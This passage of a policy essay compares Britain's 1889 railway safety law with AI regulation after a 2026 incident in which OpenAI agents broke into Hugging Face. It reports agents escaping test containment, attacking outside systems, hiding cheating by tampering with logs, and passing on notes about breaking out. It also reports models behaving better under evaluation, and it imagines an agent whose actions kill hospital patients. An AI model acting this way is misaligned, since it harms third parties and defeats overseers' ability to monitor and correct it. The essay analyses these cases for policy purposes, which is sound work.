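Testing just before release also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the facts support it. The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, and at least one of the models was internal. Requiring tests before a company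 first uses a model internally would address this danger better.

Apollo also lists the problem that a model may recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. A failed test is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety. The railways did not have this problem, because a brake that stopped a train in front of an inspector would very probably stop it the next day too.

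### Training models to behave well

All the main developers train their models to behave well, so they can clearly afford it. But nobody can yet say which training will work in situations it doesn't cover.

OpenAI presumably wanted the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to stay within its authority and report honestly on its work, but the model was worse at both than its predecessor. So even a developer with large resources and a strong motive can produce a model that behaves worse than its last one.

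Training can also make a model's behaviour worse. Apollo Research describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever graded them over their users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. Legislators should be wary of this because, if a law required every model to pass a named test, companies would have a strong incentive to train on similar cases, and a model might learn to satisfy the grader without behaving any better elsewhere.

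Outsiders do not yet know whether training also gives models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. That is one of the four questions in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI.

Alignment training is roughly where automatic couplings were in Britain in 1889. Developers have methods to try, but no one has shown which will work reliably in daily use. A law that prescribed one of them could commit developers to a method that later proves unreliable, as happened to railways with the communication cord.

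### Rules aimed at a visible sign

A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence. It showed METR's investigators that OpenAI's agents had identified the attack on Hugging Face as outside their assigned tasks. It can also reveal that a model is taking a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly.

It is uncertain how far inspectors could rely on it. Another of Apollo's questions at OpenAI is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

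A badly aimed law could make a model's written reasoning much less useful to inspectors. If a regulator fined developers for each shortcut that appeared in the reasoning, the easiest way to comply might be to train the model to stop writing about shortcuts, which a developer could do without meaning to. The model would still take shortcuts, and inspectors would have lost one of their best ways to find them.

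An inspector of lever frames did not face this risk. Railway staff could behave differently during an inspection, but a frame that blocked a dangerous combination of signals and points then also blocked it for the signalman afterwards.

A better rule would be based on what the model did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. To protect the reasoning as evidence, the rule could also require companies to keep it and disclose any training that penalised it. An inspector with access to the training records could check those disclosures. The reasoning would still be an incomplete record, because a model can take a shortcut without writing about it.

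### Safety cases, audits and published frameworks

The law can impose some duties on a company before anyone has proved that a particular safeguard works. It can require the company to explain why its system is safe, to let an auditor check the explanation, or to publish its safety plans and follow them. California's law already requires companies to publish and follow their plans.

The most demanding version is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case states the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

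Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those industries had mostly relied on detailed design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. Safety cases are attractive for AI because a regulator does not need to know which safeguard is best, and a developer can use new methods as they appear, as long as it can defend them. The American drug law of 1938 similarly required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

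OpenAI already writes safety cases for some of its training, and Transluce will be allowed to read some of the documents. But the method is immature. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative safety case in which a model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Experience alone could not show that a model meets this limit. By a common rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in T years, we can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly rate is below about 3 ÷ T, so reaching 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without such an event.

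The case therefore has to rest on argument, and the simplest argument in 2024 was that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. By September 2026 that was no longer easy to argue about hacking, because OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest threshold of cybersecurity capability. Developers now have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both arguments depend on tests and training that are still unproven.

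One objection to procedural duties is that they may certify a company's paperwork rather than the safety of its AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks as companies change their models. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

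Published frameworks have a similar weakness. A court can decide whether a company kept the promises in its framework, but it may have no standard for judging whether those promises were good enough. Companies also have a reason to make their promises vague if they can be fined for breaking them.

The objection is strongest where nobody outside the company can reject its safety case. Under the drug law, a company could not sell its product without adequate evidence. A safety case could have the same force if a regulator could refuse it. But Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and the evidence from 2026 does not suggest this has changed. A regulator would therefore have to either hold back some safe models because their developers could not prove they were safe, or approve arguments it had no good way to check.

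## The argument from the railway precedent, premise by premise

People can use the Act of 1889 to argue that a serious AI incident will lead to binding rules, or that legislators should respond to one with such rules. They can also use it to argue that the rules should resemble those of 1889, which let a regulator order companies to meet performance conditions.

Someone can accept one of these uses and reject the others, because they rest on different premises. The forecast depends mostly on whether opponents can block a Bill. The justification depends on whether legislators know enough to write a useful rule. The design depends on whether an inspector can tell if an AI safeguard works.

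### The forecast

1. Because of the Armagh accident, Parliament passed a binding safety law that would otherwise have come later or not at all.
2. A serious AI incident will happen.
3. It will put similar pressure on legislators.
4. Opponents will not be able to block a Bill.
5. So a serious AI incident will soon lead to binding rules on AI developers.

The premise about Armagh is well supported, because the minister, Hicks Beach, changed his answer to an old request six days after the accident. The argument depends most on the premise about opponents. Hicks Beach got his second Bill through by removing the clauses that had drawn serious opposition, and what remained cost most large companies little.

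The conclusion is also less certain than the premises. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of premise 2, and 80 per cent sure of each later premise if the ones before it hold, should be about 51 per cent sure (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that binding rules will come this way. Binding rules could still come another way, as the European Union's AI Act did.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had plenty of proposals. The Kill Switch Bill's sponsors almost certainly had a draft already, and the incident gave them a good moment to introduce it. They did so two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, but the text, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the breach. Eleven AI Bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI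 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

An incident may also create too little pressure. AI safety researchers have suggested tests for whether a warning shot will lead to action. The table applies some of them to Armagh and the Hugging Face attack, and its entries are judgements.

| Test | Armagh | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm vivid? | Yes, about 80 people died | No, the agents reached five datasets |
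| Is it sudden? | Yes | Yes, though the details came out over weeks |
| Does it surprise people? | The public, but hardly the inspectors | The public, but perhaps not OpenAI |
| Do people agree on the cause? | Mostly, after 26 days | They agree that AI agents did it, but not on why |
| Do people want restraint afterwards? | Yes, they wanted better brakes | Some do, while others want better AI for defence |
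| Is a remedy ready? | Yes | Partly |

The two cases are most alike in the warnings that came before them. The Great Northern of Ireland had a similar collision in 1878. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about reports of earlier "red flags" inside the company. In one of these, an agent had written notes for its successors on how to break out of the company's systems.

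People who agree that an incident was serious may still disagree about its lesson. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, thought the attack showed that the government's AI testing body needed more resources, according to *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted mandatory independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. The consumer group Public Citizen replied, in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, that the incident should end the belief that such initiatives can replace government.

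Parliament had a similar range of opinions about railways in 1888. Hutchinson's finding on the automatic brake made it harder to argue that nothing needed to change. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack did not assess OpenAI's remedies, so people could easily take the incident as support for the policy they already wanted.

The public may even blame the wrong technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) gives the example of mad cow disease, which reached people in Britain in the 1990s. The disease had spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, a practice that had little to do with genetic engineering. Yet opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans followed. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in the same years probably also contributed to the rise.

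There is good evidence that rules can come without a deadly disaster. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most scientists in the field thought the technique was not ready. China made the practice a crime only afterwards, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused too little harm to measure, but AI Impacts credits it with reinforcing American safety rules that were already getting stricter.

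These cases make some response to an AI incident seem likely, but they are a biased sample, because people remember them for the rules that followed. They are also little help in predicting how soon a response would come. The law firm CMS thinks Britain is unlikely to pass AI-specific legislation in the near term.

### The justification

1. Without a law, some railway companies would have left passengers without good brakes for many years.
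2. Compelling those companies did more good than harm.
3. Some AI developers will also neglect safeguards that could prevent serious harm.
4. After a serious incident, legislators will know enough to require something that does more good than harm.
5. So they should impose binding rules after a serious incident.

The premise about what legislators will know matters most, because a rule that doesn't work may be worse than none. The other premises don't depend on an accident. The Board of Trade knew nearly as much about the danger of non-automatic brakes in 1878 as in 1889, and a law in the early 1880s would probably have saved the people who died at Armagh. If this argument works, it justifies a rule as soon as legislators know enough to write a good one, which may be well before any disaster.

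Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, have a more basic objection to waiting, which is that the worst AI failure would leave nobody alive to legislate. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. Any disaster that could serve as a warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build AI that could defend against pandemics.

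Others answer that weaker systems will fail first, and that people can learn something about stronger systems from those failures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the recent incidents "are our warning shots", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. A more capable system might hide its cheating better, so legislators do not have to wait for one before they protect the logs.

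Some writers on AI risk also think people can become concerned enough without a catastrophe. They point out that concern grew quickly during 2026, and that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. A politician who believes that AI could kill everyone has a personal reason to act, which few MPs had on railway brakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can learn from a failure only if they nearly understand the technology. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

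This distinction is useful, but it applies to some AI failures more than others. Engineers can find out how an agent reached the internet and close that route, much as Hutchinson could explain why the simple vacuum brake failed. They usually cannot explain as fully why the agent tried to get out. Legislators can therefore learn much more from an incident about how to isolate a model than about how to train one to behave.

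#### Waiting for evidence

The opposite worry is that legislators will act before they understand what they are regulating. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on California's vetoed AI Bill of 2024, gives historical examples of this. It warns that rules based on incomplete knowledge or fear of the unknown tend to age badly, though it does not oppose regulation.

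Its clearest example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. The Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. Parliament wrote it with steam engines of 12 to 14 tons in mind, but it also covered the much lighter motor cars that came later. Parliament did not repeal the flag rule until 1896, and some commentators believe the delay cost Britain its early lead in cars.

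A rough calculation shows what someone has to believe to favour waiting. Suppose there is a small, constant risk of disaster in each of the next 20 years. A rule that starts now and removes 30 per cent of the risk prevents as much as removing it entirely for six years (0.30 × 20). A better rule that starts after five years must remove 40 per cent to do as well (0.40 × 15 = 6). In general, if the first rule removes a share *a* of the risk over *H* years, a rule that starts after *T* years must remove

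*b* = *a* × *H* ÷ (*H* − *T*)

The size of the yearly risk does not affect the answer, as long as it is small.

The calculation leaves out the costs of the rules and assumes that legislators must choose only one. If they can start with the weaker rule and improve it in year five, they get the benefit of both. The case for waiting then depends on the costs of the early rule or the difficulty of changing it. The Red Flag Act lasted 31 years, so changing a rule can be hard. But this is a stronger objection to fixed numbers in a statute than to rules that a regulator can revise.

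American steamboats also show why waiting for harm may not be enough. Congress passed a law in 1838, after a boiler explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people. Deadly explosions were common by then, but Congress still had too little technical knowledge, and the law told inspectors only to make sure that boilers were safe, without defining "safe".

In 1852, Congress replaced its vague 1838 steamboat rules only 33 days after at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*. It acted even faster than Parliament did in 1889. The new Act was much more detailed than the old one. It specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made engineers hold licences. Congress had had 14 years to see what the 1838 law lacked. Even so, poor enforcement let the *Sultana* sail with a badly repaired boiler in 1865, and more than 1,700 people died.

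Someone who wants to wait for evidence also has reason to support a duty to report incidents now. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. One difficulty is that a company may have to know whether an incident involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before it can tell whether it must report it, even though the report is supposed to help answer those questions. If companies can keep most incidents private, waiting may produce very little evidence.

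#### Overreach after a shock

Legislators may know enough to write a good rule and still write a bad one because they are frightened or angry. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Iraq had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. This example should worry reformers who keep a Bill ready for a crisis, because the same method can serve a bad policy.

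The Red Flag Act is weaker evidence of this danger, since Parliament did not pass it in response to one disaster. It built on an Act of 1861, and owners of railways and horse-drawn carriages lobbied for strict limits on a competitor. The main fault of the 1889 Act was arguably that it did too little. The minister left out couplings and footbridges to get a Bill through quickly, and shunters kept dying between wagons. A hurried law can do too little or too much, depending on who has the power to object.

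### The design

1. The Act of 1889 worked because a regulator could order known safeguards, set each company a deadline, and let it choose its equipment.
2. AI safeguards will stay useful long enough to be worth ordering.
3. The regulator will have power over everyone who could cause the harm.
4. An inspector will be able to tell whether a safeguard works.
5. So AI rules should take the same form.

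The argument depends most on the premise about inspection. If inspectors cannot tell whether a safeguard works, a regulator can order it without knowing whether it makes anyone safer.

#### Speed

The deadline for the Great Northern of Ireland came almost three years after Armagh. AI developers replace their models much faster. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Arnold and Llerena, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. An order about a particular model would take effect long after its developer had replaced it if regulators followed the 1889 timetable.

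A performance condition works better here, because a rule that a model under test must not reach outside computers makes sense for any model. Companies can also change software and test procedures faster than the railways could rebuild thousands of carriages. The regulator's speed may be the harder problem. Whitford reported that when Obernolte asked for more resources for the American testing body, a White House official agreed it could use them but said hiring was difficult.

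#### Borders and competition

A developer can train a model abroad and offer it over the internet, whereas a railway cannot move its tracks to another country to avoid an inspector. A model run in one country can also attack computers in another. Regulators can partly solve this by setting conditions for access to their market, as the European Union does. They could also regulate companies that rent out computing power. Ritchie's 1899 proposal on couplings similarly made railway companies answer for other people's wagons.

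International competition is harder to deal with. A foreign railway with cheap brakes could not take passengers from the line between Armagh and Newry, but American senators worry that strict rules would let China overtake the United States in AI. Joni Ernst, a Republican, told the September hearing that China would not pause if America did. Liu reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Both could be right, since China might control agents strictly at home and still develop more powerful models as fast as it can. Ernst's argument is much stronger against a pause than against a cheap safeguard such as isolating tests.

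#### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can copy, change and run the model. The Board of Trade could order a company to refit a carriage it had already built, but no regulator can make everyone delete their copies of a published model.

The Kill Switch Bill does not cover such models. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, called them "a difficult problem" because developers cannot fix them once they are on the internet, according to his office. A rule could still require tests before a model is published, as American drug law requires evidence of safety before a drug is sold. Such a rule would have drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model on its own computers to fight off OpenAI's agents.

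#### Behaviour under test

Hutchinson could learn something reliable by repeating the Armagh journey with a similar train, because a train runs the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Inspectors can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may become harder to read. At the September hearing, Gallego asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could no longer interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months" and explained that researchers had already found reasoning in one OpenAI model that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Researchers have no reliable solution yet.

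This objection defeats a rule that relies on passing a behavioural test, but it is much weaker against a rule about the model's surroundings. An inspector can check whether a test machine has an outside connection, or whether the model can alter its own logs, without trusting the model to behave normally. Railway engineers took a similar precaution when they fitted detectors to the points instead of trusting the levers. The AI version is less secure because a model, unlike a set of points, might search for a way around the check.

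### What happened to the nuclear comparison

Researchers have long debated a more famous precedent for AI, the control of nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. The comparison most often fails when people try to copy an institution. Many have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but software is much harder to track than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

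Hatz also notes problems that apply to any historical precedent. There is only one nuclear history, so nobody can see what would have happened if governments had acted differently. Which part of that history is most relevant may also change as AI develops, perhaps faster than researchers can publish. Early work compared AI with the discovery of fission in the 1930s, while more recent work often looks at the treaties and safety regulation that came decades later.

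The railway comparison avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns private companies under one government, and the safeguards were ordinary equipment that did not require a treaty. But it reflects the scale of the danger less well than the nuclear comparison, which includes a disaster from which the world might not recover. After a railway accident, even one that killed everyone on the train, Parliament could try again.

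Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can take concepts from it, learn which methods failed, and come to see ambitious proposals as worth discussing. For instance, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but researchers still use the plan both as a warning and as evidence that governments once considered something that bold. In the same way, a legislator can borrow the idea of an enabling power from the railway precedent, and learn from the failed communication cord of 1868, without assuming that an AI model is much like a train.

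### A hospital network

Suppose an AI developer is testing whether a new model can break into a copy of a hospital's computer network. Someone sets up the test wrongly, and one agent gets into the real network of a group of six hospitals. It disables the login system to complete its task. For 14 hours, doctors cannot see test results or prescriptions, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. Seven patients die who would probably have lived otherwise.

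At first the hospitals would probably suspect criminals, because they often attack hospitals for ransom. Some of the seven patients were already very ill, so doctors might disagree about which deaths the outage caused. Suppose the developer searches its transcripts and identifies its agent on day 6. If an independent investigator then took 26 days, as Hutchinson did, the findings would arrive on day 32. That would leave 45 days of the eleven weeks for a Bill, and the second railway Bill took a month.

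Existing law would help a little. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death, so unlike the Hugging Face attack, this incident would clearly be reportable. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Even if Congress had passed the Kill Switch Bill, it might not apply. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says the government could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Seven deaths would not be enough unless officials decided that the developer had lost control, and the agent had already stopped by then.

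Legislators could sort the possible responses by how ready they are:

| Response | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report every serious unauthorised entry into an outside system | Within eleven weeks | Needs a clear definition but no new technology |
| Keep logs where the model cannot change them | Within eleven weeks | Useful whatever caused the accident |
| Give a public investigator access to staff, records and models | Within eleven weeks | Railway inspectors had similar access |
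| Isolate models during hacking tests | Within eleven weeks, as a performance condition | Developers already do this, though not reliably |
| Give a regulator an enabling power | Within eleven weeks, if few people object | Its subjects and limits need careful drafting |
| Set detailed isolation standards for shared data centres | By later order | Engineers need to agree on workable methods |
| Extend the rules to a developer's everyday use of its models | By later order | Some useful work needs real connections |
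| Set minimum protection and backup procedures for hospitals | By later order | Small hospitals need time and perhaps money |
| Require proof that a model will stay within its authority | After more research | Nobody can yet provide reliable proof |
| Require reliable detection of models that behave differently under test | After more research | Current methods can miss it |

The hospital measures belong in the table because people other than developers can also reduce the harm. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. A law that imposed new duties on small hospitals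 might have to help them meet the cost, as the 1889 Act helped poor railways to borrow.

Legislators would also have to decide who compensates the families of those killed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, Liu reported. Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Lawyers know how to write such a rule, so it could pass within eleven weeks, but developers would probably oppose it more strongly than a reporting duty. Criminal charges would be more difficult, because many criminal laws require proof of a person's intent.

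The right choice depends on what the investigator finds. If someone left a connection open by mistake, an isolation rule with a check before each test would probably have prevented the deaths. If the agent escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents did, the rule would help less, and the regulator might need to require physically separate computers. If the hospitals had bought the agent to manage their own network, a rule about tests would not have protected the seven patients.

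A full investigation might take much longer than 26 days. Legislators could pass the measures on reporting, logs and investigation without waiting for it, since these would be useful whatever the cause. They could also give the regulator power over isolation at the same time and let it choose the details after the report. They would have more reason to hold back from a ban on AI in hospitals, which might be popular soon after the incident but would not have stopped an agent that was never supposed to be in a hospital.
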